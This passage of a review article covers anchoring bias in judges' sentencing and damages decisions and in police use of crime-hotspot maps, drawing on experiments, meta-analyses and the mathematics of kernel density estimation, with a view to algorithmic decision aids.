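# Anchoring in police and judicial decisions: the courtroom and crime-mapping studies, and what they mean for algorithmic decision aids

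## Anchoring, and where police and courts meet a first number or map

Anchoring is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen. The number may be informative, like the asking price of a house, or uninformative, like the result of spinning a wheel. Psychologists have studied the effect for about half a century, at first with general-knowledge questions and later with house prices, negotiations and legal decisions.

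Anchoring matters to police and courts because they make uncertain judgments, often after seeing a suggested answer. A judge who sets a prison term must turn a person's conduct into a number of months, and nothing in the case file determines the right number. An officer who plans patrols must guess where next month's burglaries will happen. The suggested answer may come from a decision aid, which is software that gives a score, map, recommendation or draft to a person who keeps the final decision. Researchers interpret this situation differently. Some expect the first input to influence even experts, and expect reminders to think harder to do little to prevent it. Others point out that moving toward a good tool's output is reasonable, and is presumably why the agency bought the tool. A third group has observed judges working with such tools and found that the judges mostly rely on their own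 judgment.

### The wheel of fortune

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) used the term anchoring for cases where people start from an initial value and adjust it too little, so that different starting points lead to different estimates. In their best-known demonstration, participants watched the spin of a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

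People can produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which is smaller when the sequence ascends.

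That 1974 definition combines the effect with an explanation of it, that people adjust from the anchor but stop too early. Later work has cast doubt on the explanation, so it is safer to define the effect separately. An anchor is a number, map or other first input that a person sees before making a judgement. The anchoring effect is the shift of that judgement toward the anchor, compared with the judgements of people who saw a different anchor or none.

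### How researchers set up and measure the effect

Two kinds of experiment test for anchoring. In one, half the participants see a high anchor and half see a low one. In the other, some participants see an anchor and a control group sees none. The high-against-low design is good at detecting whether the first input matters, but it does not measure what people would have decided without one. An agency about to introduce a score where it had none needs the comparison with a control group.

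Experiments also differ in how people meet the anchor. In the standard paradigm, participants first answer a comparative question (is the Mississippi longer or shorter than 2,000 miles?) and then give their own figure. In the basic paradigm, they merely come across the number. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack (2004), in *Anchoring effect*, describe an extreme case of the latter, in which people copied out five pages of numbers between 4421 and 4579 and then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer over the next forty years. They gave higher estimates than people who had copied out words. An officer who has to mark on a form whether the right risk level is above or below the recommended one is answering a comparative question, while an officer who sees a score in the corner of a screen is closer to the basic paradigm.

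Two measures of size recur in the literature. The anchoring index goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, who first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchors and then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other people. The index is the difference between two groups' average answers (M), divided by the difference between the anchors they saw (A):

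$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

An index of 0 means no pull and 1 means full adoption of the anchor. The wheel of fortune gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Where there is a control group, its average stands in for the missing anchor. The other measure is the effect size d, which divides the same difference in answers by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people within a group differ from one another:

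$$d = \frac{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}{SD}$$

In an invented example, crime analysts estimate next month's burglaries in a district. Those who first see the number 20 answer 34 on average, those who first see 60 answer 46, and the standard deviation is 15. The index is 12/40, or 0.30, and d is 12/15, or 0.80, which is large by the usual rule of thumb. If the analysts agreed more closely and the standard deviation were 6, the index would still be 0.30, but d would be 2.0. A large d can therefore reflect either a strong anchor or little variation among people's estimates.

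The study design also affects d. Suppose that analysts who see no number answer 40. Comparing them with the analysts who saw 60 still gives an index of 0.30 (6/20), but d falls to 0.40 (6/15), half the earlier value, because the comparison covers half the distance. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), give a second reason to expect smaller values from studies with a control group: people who receive no anchor tend to bring their own, which spreads out their answers. They analysed the two designs separately, and any comparison of d across designs should take these differences into account.

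### Four accounts of the mechanism

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away from it step by step until they reach a plausible value. Since plausible values form a range, someone who starts from a high anchor stops at the top of the range, and someone who starts from a low one stops at the bottom. If this is right, more time and effort should weaken the effect, so judges should anchor less when they have longer to decide.

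Adjustment does not easily explain why plausible anchors work too, since they give people no reason to start adjusting. Epley and Gilovich (2004), in *Are adjustments insufficient?*, therefore narrowed the account. They found that people adjust from an anchor they generate themselves and know to be wrong but close, but not from an anchor of uncertain accuracy that somebody else supplies. A person asked for the freezing point of vodka, for example, thinks of water, knows that 0°C is too warm, and works downward. Prosecutors' demands and risk scores are anchors of uncertain accuracy supplied by somebody else.

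Numeric priming is the simplest explanation of anchoring: seeing a number makes it come to mind more easily, and this influences the next numerical answer. If so, what the number refers to should not matter, and a case number could shift a sentence about as much as a prosecutor's demand. The effect should also fade quickly, since people see other numbers all day. The results from copying pages of numbers fit this account, but much of the other evidence does not. Mussweiler and colleagues report that a question about the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifts later estimates of its height more than estimates of its width, though the number is the same, and that anchoring can survive a week's delay. *Evidence against subliminal anchoring* (Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, 2021) reports two attempts to replicate priming with numbers flashed too fast to notice, and both failed.

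Selective accessibility attributes anchoring to the facts people recall. To decide whether the target is above or below the anchor, a person briefly considers that it might equal the anchor and recalls facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind most easily when the person makes an estimate. Mussweiler and Strack, who developed the account, asked people whether the average German car cost more or less than a high figure (40,000 marks) or a low one (20,000 marks). People were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" after the high figure, and words tied to cheap cars, such as "VW", after the low one. If the same thing happens in court, a high number would make the aggravating facts of a case easiest for a judge to recall, and deliberately recalling facts on the other side should help. This was the leading account for years, but later researchers failed to replicate a key result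 behind it.

In scale distortion, an anchor changes how people use a scale without changing what they believe about the thing they are judging. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), which argues that a reluctance to make extreme adjustments also causes anchoring, illustrates scale distortion with the weight of a giraffe. Somebody might find 1,000 pounds a reasonable guess. After thinking about a small weight, 1,000 pounds feels like a lot, so the same person gives a lower number even though they imagine the giraffe to be just as big. If sentencing works this way, a judge who has heard a high number gives a longer sentence without thinking any worse of the defendant, because the number affects only how the judge converts that opinion into months.

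The scale-distortion account predicts that another number on the same scale should overwrite the first. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people. A device like a slot machine produced a random number up to 1,000, participants said whether an object such as the Eiffel Tower measured more or less than that many metres, and they repeated this for thirteen objects. They then estimated the sizes, with twelve other questions in metres between each anchor and its estimate. The original anchors still had a clear effect. Estimates differed by about 234 metres between the lowest and highest possible anchor, an index of roughly 0.23, while the anchor for the immediately preceding object had no reliable effect. The result does not rule out the account, since Bahník notes that participants might have formed their estimates early and remembered them. Harris and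 Speekenbrink's *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (2016) also provides evidence that an anchor in one unit can sometimes shift an answer in another, which should not happen if anchors work by distorting a scale.

### What time pressure did to the adjustment account

Of the four, insufficient adjustment had held up best through the replication failures of the past decade. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) then tested it directly in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. If people adjust away from an anchor step by step, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to it. They ran four studies with 898 people in total and registered the hypotheses and analyses in advance.

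In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint of half or twice the true length. A two-minute limit for the whole list cut the median working time from 266 seconds to 124. The gap in estimates between high-anchor and low-anchor rivers was 1,629 kilometres under the limit and 1,507 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the fourth study, 368 people answered standard anchoring questions, some with a limit of seven seconds per answer. The anchors had a large effect, and time pressure did not increase it. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

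The two middle studies deserve less weight because they used unusual response formats to allow fast answers, and the ordinary anchoring effect disappeared, so there was no effect for time pressure to strengthen. The model also never specified how long a step takes, so a defender can always propose that adjustment finishes within a fraction of a second. Röseler and colleagues find that unlikely. They reject one-way adjustment but keep the broader idea of adjustment, and suggest that people may overshoot and come back.

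Other evidence for the account has weakened too. A public record of replications lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's 2006 paper *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*; one failed and the other gave mixed results. There is also evidence for a version of the account in which it is reasonable to stop adjusting early, because each further step takes time and past some point the extra accuracy is not worth it. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on predicting bus arrivals in which the bias varied with the penalties for time and error, as this version requires. Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike the usual ones that the result may not be anchoring. No account currently explains all the findings, and several processes may well produce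 the same shift. The effect itself is much better established than any explanation of it, at least where people read a number and write one down.

### First inputs in police and court work

In criminal courts, the judge often hears the prosecutor's demand, a specific prison term, before choosing a sentence. Many systems also have a guideline range, the span of months that sentencing rules recommend for a given offence and criminal record. In civil cases, the plaintiff names a sum, and a statute may impose a damages cap, a maximum for certain kinds of award. A cap may act as an anchor even when the award would otherwise have been far below it.

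Decision aids add two more, risk scores and hotspot maps. A risk score is a tool's estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. A hotspot map shades areas by the estimated density of recorded crime. The estimates often come from kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded crime over the surrounding area and adds up the results.

Unlike the number from a wheel of fortune, these inputs may be informative, and some are legally binding. Bystranowski and colleagues sorted legal anchors by relevance. They counted caps and awards in similar cases as relevant, figures from the parties as potentially relevant (a plaintiff knows something about the harm but has a financial interest in the award), and numbers from unrelated cases as irrelevant. Where a risk score falls in that scheme depends on how accurate the tool is. Any movement toward a random number is an error,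 but a person may move too far, too little or about the right amount toward an informative one. Research on advice measures this movement as the "weight of advice", the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then moves.

A map has no single number on it, so the anchoring index can't be applied until somebody converts the shading into a quantity. Wesslen and colleagues note that researchers have already studied anchoring with interactive charts and other displays. Findings about typed numbers may carry over to shaded maps, but this needs to be tested, because the effect reversed in one visual format. In that format, used in the time-pressure experiments, people clicked on a line to show the distance between two cities, with the anchor marked on the line. Raising the anchor by 100 kilometres lowered their estimates by about 56 kilometres.

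### Three things that look like anchoring

A default is the setting a program uses unless the user changes it. People who keep a default may have made no judgement at all. Researchers can often see this in the data, because kept defaults fall exactly on the preset value, whereas anchored answers scatter around a shifted average. The same value can be both a default and an anchor. If a form arrives with "medium risk" filled in, some officers will leave it, and others will change it but stay closer to medium than they would have if the field had been blank.

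Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking out and favouring evidence for something one already believes. Anchoring is partly similar in the selective accessibility account, in which people recall facts that fit the anchor. But anchoring requires no prior belief. The people who watched the wheel land on 65 had no theory about African membership of the United Nations to defend. Confirmation bias can also occur without a number, as when a detective discounts an alibi because the suspect seems guilty.

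Automation bias means relying on an automated output when other available evidence should have changed the decision. Unlike anchoring, it depends on the output coming from a machine. An experimenter can separate the two by attributing the same figure to a machine, a colleague or chance. If the figure shifts decisions equally in all three cases, the cause is anchoring, but if it does so only when attributed to a machine, trust in machines is the likelier cause.

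An agency's own records rarely allow such a comparison. They usually contain the number of overrides, which are decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation. A low number is consistent with anchoring, people keeping the default, automation bias, or a tool that is right most of the time.

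## The view that any first number pulls a judge: the courtroom experiments

Experimenters can isolate the effect of a number by randomly assigning which one each judge sees. Two groups of researchers have done much of this work with legal professionals. In Germany, the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave judges and lawyers criminal case files and asked them to choose a sentence. In the United States, the law professors Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich asked judges at conferences to decide hypothetical cases. Both groups concluded that irrelevant numbers affect the sentence or award, and that legal experience does not prevent this.

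### Why a sentence may have no true value

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, compare the usual picture of sentencing to an IQ test. A test-taker has a true score, which any single test measures with some error. In the same way, each offender supposedly has a correct sentence, which judges miss because of prejudice, politics or a bad mood. On this view, sentences should converge without those influences.

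Rachlinski and colleagues argue that judges' numbers are "constructed in a case-by-case fashion". A judge knows that a murderer deserves more punishment than a shoplifter, but can't work out a number of months from that ranking alone. A figure that happens to be in view can therefore influence the number the judge chooses. If this is right, anchoring is part of how judges arrive at sentences, and even a careful and unprejudiced judge would be prone to it.

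In *Blind or Biased?*, a review of the German experiments, Englich (2006) reports that experienced judges who read the same case file reached very different decisions. These ranged from acquittal to fifteen months in prison for a shoplifting file, and from acquittal to five and a half years for a rape file. The judges disagreed this much even though penal codes limit the range of sentences and training teaches judges which facts count, safeguards that might be expected to keep an arbitrary number from mattering. Such varied decisions leave plenty of room for an anchor to influence them, but they aren't evidence that anchors cause the disagreement, since some judges may be harsher than others.

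### From a student's demand to a throw of the dice

Englich and Mussweiler published the first of these experiments in 2001. Trial judges with more than fifteen years' experience on average sentenced the defendant in the rape case after considering a prosecutor's demand of either 34 or 12 months. The "prosecutor" was a computer science student, so the demand carried no legal authority. Mussweiler and colleagues report that the judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. In terms of the anchoring index:

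$$\text{anchoring index} \approx \frac{8}{34 - 12} \approx 0.36$$

For every extra month the student demanded, then, the judges added about eleven days. The wheel of fortune gave the same index.

Bystranowski and colleagues list three experiments from the 2001 paper, with 19, 44 and 16 participants. The judges with fifteen years' experience were the group of 16, so the eight-month difference is between two groups of about eight people. The effect size d was 0.92, which is large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than twice that value. The 19-person experiment gave a d of 1.58, with an interval entirely above zero. Englich and Mussweiler also found that the anchor moved law students about as much as judges. They concluded that experience makes no difference, but with only 16 judges they could have missed quite a large difference.

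With Strack, they then removed the reasons a judge might have for taking the number seriously. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) contains four studies. In the first, a journalist telephoned during a break in the trial and asked some participants whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and others whether it would be higher or lower than three. The second used the case of a woman who had shoplifted from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of thirteen years' experience, saw a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months on probation. They read in the instructions that the number was random.

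In the third study, participants threw dice to produce the prosecutor's demand and wrote it on their own questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Most participants (79%) said the number was irrelevant to their decision. In all three studies, people who saw the higher number still gave longer sentences. The samples were 42, 39 and 52 people, and the effect sizes (d) were 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80.

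The fourth study examined the mechanism behind anchoring. Arguments against the defendant came to mind more easily after a high demand than after a low one, as the selective accessibility account predicts.

According to Englich's review, the people who threw the dice in the dice study were junior lawyers with their first practical experience of criminal courts, although many people, including Rachlinski and colleagues, describe it as a study of judges. The experienced judges and prosecutors took part in the study where the instructions only told participants that the demand was random. That study is good evidence about experienced professionals, but it had only 39 participants, and Englich concedes that some of them may not have believed the instructions.

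Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, used a similar shoplifting file and the same two demands, but did not call the demands random. Their experts were also junior lawyers, who had recently graduated and just begun to work in court. Before sentencing, participants spent about ten minutes describing a happy or a sad event in their lives. Sad lawyers gave an average of 4.85 months after the low demand and 7.44 after the high one, while happy lawyers gave 5.42 and 8.60. The anchoring index was 0.43 for sad lawyers and 0.53 for happy lawyers.

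Students of other subjects, who served as laypeople, also followed the demand when they were sad (3.07 against 6.19 months), but it hardly affected them when they were happy (5.02 against 5.28). Englich and Soder argue that happy people think less thoroughly and so recall fewer facts that fit the anchor, while experts work through a file in much the same way whatever their mood. The eight groups had only about twenty people each, so the mood result needs repeating. The lawyers also felt surer of their sentences than the laypeople, at 6.4 against 4.8 on a nine-point scale, and Englich reports the same of judges compared with junior lawyers. An official's confidence in a number is therefore weak evidence that an anchor didn't affect it.

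These experiments may have produced a larger effect than would occur in court, because participants typically had to say whether the suggested number was too high or too low before they gave a sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, object that no court requires this of a judge and that the effect can disappear without the question. They cite an experiment Englich published in 2005, in which a spectator shouted a sentence into the courtroom. Bystranowski and colleagues list two comparisons from that paper (d = 0.92 and d = 0.16), and the smaller is presumably the one without the question.

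The pooled legal studies give little support to the idea that asking a comparative question makes much difference to anchoring. In studies with a control group, the effect size (d) was about the same with the question (0.59) as without it (0.58). In studies comparing a high anchor with a low one, d was 1.06 with the question and 0.78 without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Frivolous motions and television awards

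In an early experiment by the American group, federal magistrate judges read about a plaintiff badly injured by a delivery truck and decided how much to award in damages. Half of them first had to rule on the defendant's motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of case in federal court. Nearly all of them rejected the motion, as they should have. The judges who ruled on the motion awarded $882,000 on average, while those who had seen no motion awarded $1,249,000, which gives an anchoring index of 0.31.

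In another experiment, administrative law judges awarded damages to an employee whose boss had racially abused and then dismissed her. In her testimony she mentioned a similar case on a "court TV show". The median award was $6,250 when the file left out the sum that the television plaintiff had won, and $50,000 when it gave that sum as $415,300. The median rose eightfold, but the index is only 0.11 because the anchor was so far above what judges would otherwise have awarded.

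Rachlinski and colleagues are frank about the weakness of this earlier work, which is that most of the anchors could have told the judges something. A defendant who says a case is worth less than $75,000 may be signalling that the injuries are minor. They regard the German dice study as the only one with a plainly irrelevant anchor, and worry that dice are so odd that participants may not have taken the exercise seriously. For their 2015 article they therefore looked for anchors that occur in ordinary court work and carry no information about the case. (They also tested a remedy, in a fourth study.)

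### Sentencing in months or in years

The simplest of the new studies varied the unit of the sentence instead of giving judges a numerical anchor. At a 2010 conference in Denver, 135 American judges read about a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar and pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. Half of the questionnaires asked for a sentence in years and half in months. Judges who answered in years gave 9.7 years on average, and those who answered in months gave 66.4 months, or about 5.5 years. Half of the judges who answered in years chose nine years or more, but only 22% of those who answered in months chose more than nine years.

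Judges can easily convert years to months, so the unit would have made no difference if they had settled on a punishment before writing it down. This result therefore supports the idea that they construct the number on the spot. Rachlinski and colleagues considered whether the word "years" might have suggested a more serious crime, since some states use months for minor offences and years for grave ones. They think the shift was too large for that, and that no experienced judge would mistake manslaughter for a minor offence. They don't conclude that courts which sentence in months are more lenient, because judges probably get used to their own scale. The risk is greatest when people are new to a scale, as they would be in the first months after an agency adopts a scoring tool.

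### Caps on damages

A damages cap is irrelevant to how much a minor injury is worth. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978 and tied the cap to inflation, so Canadian judges know it exists but probably don't know its exact amount. Rachlinski and colleagues gave 115 of them a case about a programmer with lasting neck stiffness and headaches after a road accident. Some files mentioned the current cap, which was between about $332,000 and $367,000 depending on the year. The median award was $85,000 when the file mentioned the cap and $57,500 when it didn't.

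Almost all of that difference came from one version of the file. When the defendant mentioned the cap, the median rose from $45,000 to $100,000. It rose from $87,500 to $97,500 when the plaintiff mentioned the cap, and from $55,000 to $60,000 when the file gave no source. If the number alone influenced judges, its effect should be the same whoever mentioned it. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have taken the defendant's reminder as a sign that the defendant feared a large award. If so, their response was an inference about the case.

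The results are also noisy. The medians of $45,000 and $87,500 come from two groups of fewer than twenty judges who saw no cap, in 2010 and 2011. These medians differ by more than the overall effect of the reminder.

The New York result is cleaner. Among 65 newly elected judges, half read that the parties agreed that a statutory cap of $750,000 applied, a limit the researchers had invented. Their median award was $250,000, compared with $100,000 for the others, an index of 0.23. Nobody wanted to award more than $750,000, so the cap restrained no one, but it raised the awards. However, these judges had no previous judicial experience and had never heard of the cap. They may reasonably have guessed that a legislature sets a cap of that size because awards in such cases can be high.

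### The previous case on the list

The study of case order comes closest to testing an anchor that carries no information. Judges sentenced two unrelated defendants in random order, one for manslaughter and one for a much less serious offence, so the first sentence could anchor the second. Rachlinski and colleagues ran the experiment with about 75 newly appointed US military judges, 39 judges in Arizona and 62 in the Netherlands. The table gives average sentences in years.

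| Judges | Offence | When sentenced first | When sentenced second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Threat with an unloaded gun | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Military | Manslaughter | 8.52 | 6.65 |
| Arizona | Assault | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Arizona | Manslaughter | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| Dutch | Assault | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Dutch | Manslaughter | 6.46 | 5.79 |

The military judges' sentences fit the theory best. Judges who sentenced the threat first gave almost two years less for the manslaughter, and those who sentenced the manslaughter first gave five or six months more for the threat. In Arizona and the Netherlands, only the sentence for the lesser offence changed reliably. The two manslaughter averages in Arizona are practically the same, and the Dutch difference could easily be due to chance. Much of the increase in the Dutch assault sentences was suspended time, which the defendant would not normally serve.

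Rachlinski and colleagues are unsure why the heavier sentences mostly held steady. They suggest that judges felt freer to raise a short sentence than to lower a long one. Arizona law may also have contributed, since it sets a presumptive sentence of 10.5 years and a minimum of seven for this manslaughter. The military judges had a fifteen-year maximum to guide them and were new to the job. But the Dutch judges had thirteen years' experience on average, and their sentences for assault still depended heavily on which case they had read first.

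Some judges may instead have deliberately kept the two sentences in proportion. A judge who has just given one defendant a year for waving an unloaded gun may feel bound to sentence the next defendant on a consistent scale. That would be a poor policy for unrelated cases, but the data can't distinguish it from anchoring. Either way, a defendant's sentence depends on who else was on the list that morning.

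### When the defence names a number too

Most of these experiments give the judge one suggested number, but in a German trial the prosecution demands a sentence and then the defence does. Englich argued that this order harms the accused, because even defence lawyers shift their own recommendation toward the prosecutor's number. She suggested that defendants might do better if their lawyers spoke first. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, counters with evidence that people weighing an ambiguous case give most weight to the assessment they heard last.

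Imhoff and Nickolaus tested this with 475 advanced law students and preregistered their predictions and analysis. The case file described a man who walked into a bar, saw his partner kissing someone else and killed him with a blow from a bottle. It included police, medical and witness reports and the relevant law. The students read both closing speeches, in one order or the other, and then chose a sentence without first being asked to judge the demands in the speeches.

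When the defence asked for 75 months, raising the prosecution's demand from 105 to 153 months increased the average sentence from about 89 months to 103. When the prosecution asked for 153 months, lowering the defence's request from 75 to 27 months reduced the average from 103 to about 85. Reversing the order of the speeches had almost no effect on the sentences. Across all groups, the average sentence rose by 0.29 months for each extra month in the prosecution's demand and by 0.37 months for each extra month in the defence's. These values are similar to the index from the 2001 experiment and come from a far larger sample. In that sample, the defence's number influenced sentences at least as much as the prosecution's.

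The students' sentences varied more when the two demands were further apart, which the averages do not show. When the demands were 30 months apart, the standard deviation of the sentences was 14 to 21 months. When they were 126 months apart but had the same midpoint, it was 28 to 31 months. If everyone had settled on the midpoint, the spread would have stayed the same. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some people follow one side and some the other. A second number may therefore leave the average looking balanced while making individual sentences less predictable. This matters to an agency that hopes to neutralise a tool's score by showing another figure beside it.

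Imhoff and Nickolaus leave open whether any of this is a bias. A demand from a trained lawyer who knows the case is information, so moving toward it may be sensible. Their experiment shows that such numbers influence decisions, but not that the influence is excessive.

### What the pooled studies add

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 effects from 29 experimental studies on legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. Anchors shifted decisions by a d of 0.58 compared with a control group, and the difference between high and low anchors was 0.91. Both estimates are clearly above zero. Results varied widely, even among professionals. In a project on international arbitrators, one experiment found an effect of 1.75, while two comparisons in another found effects of 0.03 and 0.36.

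Expertise seems to reduce anchoring a little, if at all. In studies with a control group, the anchoring effect was d = 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople. In comparisons of high and low anchors, it was 0.84 and 0.94, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant. The professional category also includes trainees and 244 law students as well as judges, so the comparisons can't show whether long experience as a judge makes a difference. The pooled data are evidence against the idea that legal training makes people immune to anchoring.

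Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that this had inflated the averages. Their correction lowers the two figures to 0.40 and 0.62, though they warn that such corrections are unreliable when results vary as much as these do. The corrected figure still helps interpret the German experiments. If the true difference between high and low anchors is 0.62, an experiment with 42 people will produce a statistically significant result only about half the time. When several small studies all find a significant effect, then, either chance helped a little or other studies that found no significant effect went unpublished.

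The broadest evidence comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects from every field in which researchers have studied anchoring. The average effect is 0.825 in Hedges' g, which is close to d but corrects for small samples. It stays large after an adjustment for extensive publication bias. The exceptions count against the view that any number will do. Effects are weaker, or vanish, when people merely come across a number without comparing it to anything, when the number belongs to a different dimension, and when it is random. Incentives and debiasing attempts are also associated with smaller effects.

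Several of these conditions apply in court. A judge merely comes across a number on an unrelated document, and has professional reasons to get a sentence right. The legal studies show a similar pattern, though less clearly. In comparisons of high and low anchors, d was 0.72 for irrelevant numbers and 1.08 for figures from one of the parties. In comparisons with a control group, the difference almost disappears (0.52 for irrelevant anchors and 0.59 for relevant ones). Irrelevant numbers do seem to influence legal decision-makers, but probably less than numbers that somebody has a reason to put forward.

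### Paper cases and repeat experiments

All of the courtroom experiments used invented cases. Engel explains that courts can't ethically assign real defendants to a high or a low anchor, and that confidentiality rules keep researchers away from deliberations. An invented case also lets researchers change one number and nothing else. But the decisions have no real consequences, and Imhoff and Nickolaus think that participants in such studies probably process the file less thoroughly and rely more on shortcuts, which would exaggerate anchoring. Rachlinski and colleagues similarly concede that the judges in their damages study may have been looking for an easy cue to the value of the injury.

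The German case files contained expert opinions, witness statements and extracts from the penal code, and participants judged them realistic and complete. In the pooled studies with a control group, the anchoring effect was only slightly smaller with longer written files than with short ones (0.43 against 0.55). But a real judge also hears evidence over hours or days and must usually give reasons. Some research suggests that having to explain a decision weakens anchoring, although Rachlinski's group found no such benefit when they asked administrative law judges for explanations. Studies of court records avoid the artificial setting, but prosecutors demand longer sentences in worse cases, so a link between demand and sentence may reflect the severity of the case rather than anchoring.

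Anchoring in general has replicated unusually well. Imhoff and Nickolaus point to a large project that repeated Jacowitz and Kahneman's general-knowledge questions and found effects two to three times the original size. The German group has had one failed replication, which FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* records. It was of Mussweiler and Englich's experiment with numbers flashed too fast to notice. That experiment had nothing to do with sentencing, so the failure is weak evidence on whether a judge follows a plainly visible number.

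Imhoff and Nickolaus ran the closest independent check on the sentencing studies, with a sample more than twice as large as those of the six German experiments from 2001 and 2006 combined. They confirmed that people with legal training move toward the figures that the two sides propose, but did not test numbers from dice or a journalist's question. The evidence that judges follow numbers they have no reason to consider still comes mainly from those small German samples and from the case-order study, in which all three groups of judges gave longer sentences for the lesser offence after a manslaughter case.

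## The view that police experts settle for the first map: the crime-mapping studies

The courtroom experiments used numbers as anchors, but an officer planning patrols is more likely to start from a map. The evidence on maps is much thinner, and most of it comes from one study. Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, describe how 60 people in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, used a crime-mapping program. The police participants kept the first map, while the other participants tried different settings. Haque and colleagues call this anchoring bias. If they are right, whoever chooses a program's initial settings also influences where patrols go, since those settings can change where hotspots appear and how many there are.

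### How crime reports become a hotspot map

The Milwaukee program used kernel density estimation (KDE), one of the most common methods in police crime labs. KDE treats each recorded crime as a small hill, highest at the place where the crime happened. It adds up the heights of all the hills at every point, and the map shades the points with the highest totals as hotspots. For n crimes at places x₁ to xₙ, the estimated density at a point x is

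$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n h^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{D(x, x_i)}{h}\right)$$

The user can change three parts of this formula: the kernel K, the bandwidth h and the distance metric D.

| Setting | Default | Other options | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Gaussian | Tophat, Epanechnikov, linear | The shape of each hill |
| Bandwidth | 0.005 | 0.0025, 0.0075, 0.01 | The width of each hill |
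| Distance metric | Euclidean | Manhattan, Chebyshev | How the program measures the distance from a crime |

These options allow 48 different maps of the same crimes. A Gaussian kernel makes a bell-shaped hill that fades out gradually. The other kernels make hills that end at the bandwidth. A tophat kernel makes a cylinder, a linear kernel makes a cone and an Epanechnikov kernel makes a dome.

Three distance measures give different results for a point 0.003 east and 0.004 north of a theft. The Euclidean distance is the straight line, 0.005. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the two legs, 0.007, which is how far a driver would travel on a street grid. The Chebyshev distance is the longer leg, 0.004. A Euclidean hill therefore has a round base, a Manhattan hill a diamond-shaped one and a Chebyshev hill a square one.

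Haque and colleagues call setting the bandwidth the user's crucial task. A large bandwidth gives a smooth map that may hide local detail, and a small one gives a spotty map that follows individual past crimes too closely. The bandwidth is presumably in degrees, since Google's geocoding service supplied the coordinates. In Milwaukee, 0.005 degrees is about 550 metres from north to south and 400 metres from east to west.

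Suppose that thieves stole two cars at places 0.012 apart. To see whether the map shows one hotspot or two, put the thefts at −s and +s on a line, so that s is half the distance between them. With Gaussian hills, the total height along the line (leaving out a constant) and its curvature at the midpoint are

$$g(x) = e^{-(x-s)^2/2h^2} + e^{-(x+s)^2/2h^2}, \qquad g''(0) = \frac{2}{h^2}\left(\frac{s^2}{h^2}-1\right)e^{-s^2/2h^2}$$

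If the curvature is positive, there is a dip at the midpoint and a peak on either side. This happens only when s is greater than h, which means the thefts are more than twice the bandwidth apart. That threshold is 0.010 at the default bandwidth of 0.005, and 0.015 at the next option, 0.0075. Two thefts between 0.010 and 0.015 apart therefore appear as two hotspots at the default, but at 0.0075 they merge into a single hotspot halfway between them, where no theft occurred.

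Even at the default, the density at the midpoint is about 91% of the density at the peaks, so a person looking at the shading might well count one hotspot. The result also depends on the kernel. An Epanechnikov hill ends at the bandwidth, so at 0.0075 neither hill reaches the other theft and each theft keeps its own peak. On a real map, each hill is usually a cluster of many crimes, and a small cluster has to be even farther from a large one to stay visible.

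### Sixty people and three maps

Haque and colleagues ran their study between May and August 2019, using police records of robbery, larceny and vehicle theft from 2012 to 2017. They recruited 39 community members with no relevant background, 14 technical participants who knew software engineering or data science, and seven law enforcement agents. The agents worked for police departments and had used crime maps before. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and began with an explanation of the settings and how changing them would change the map.

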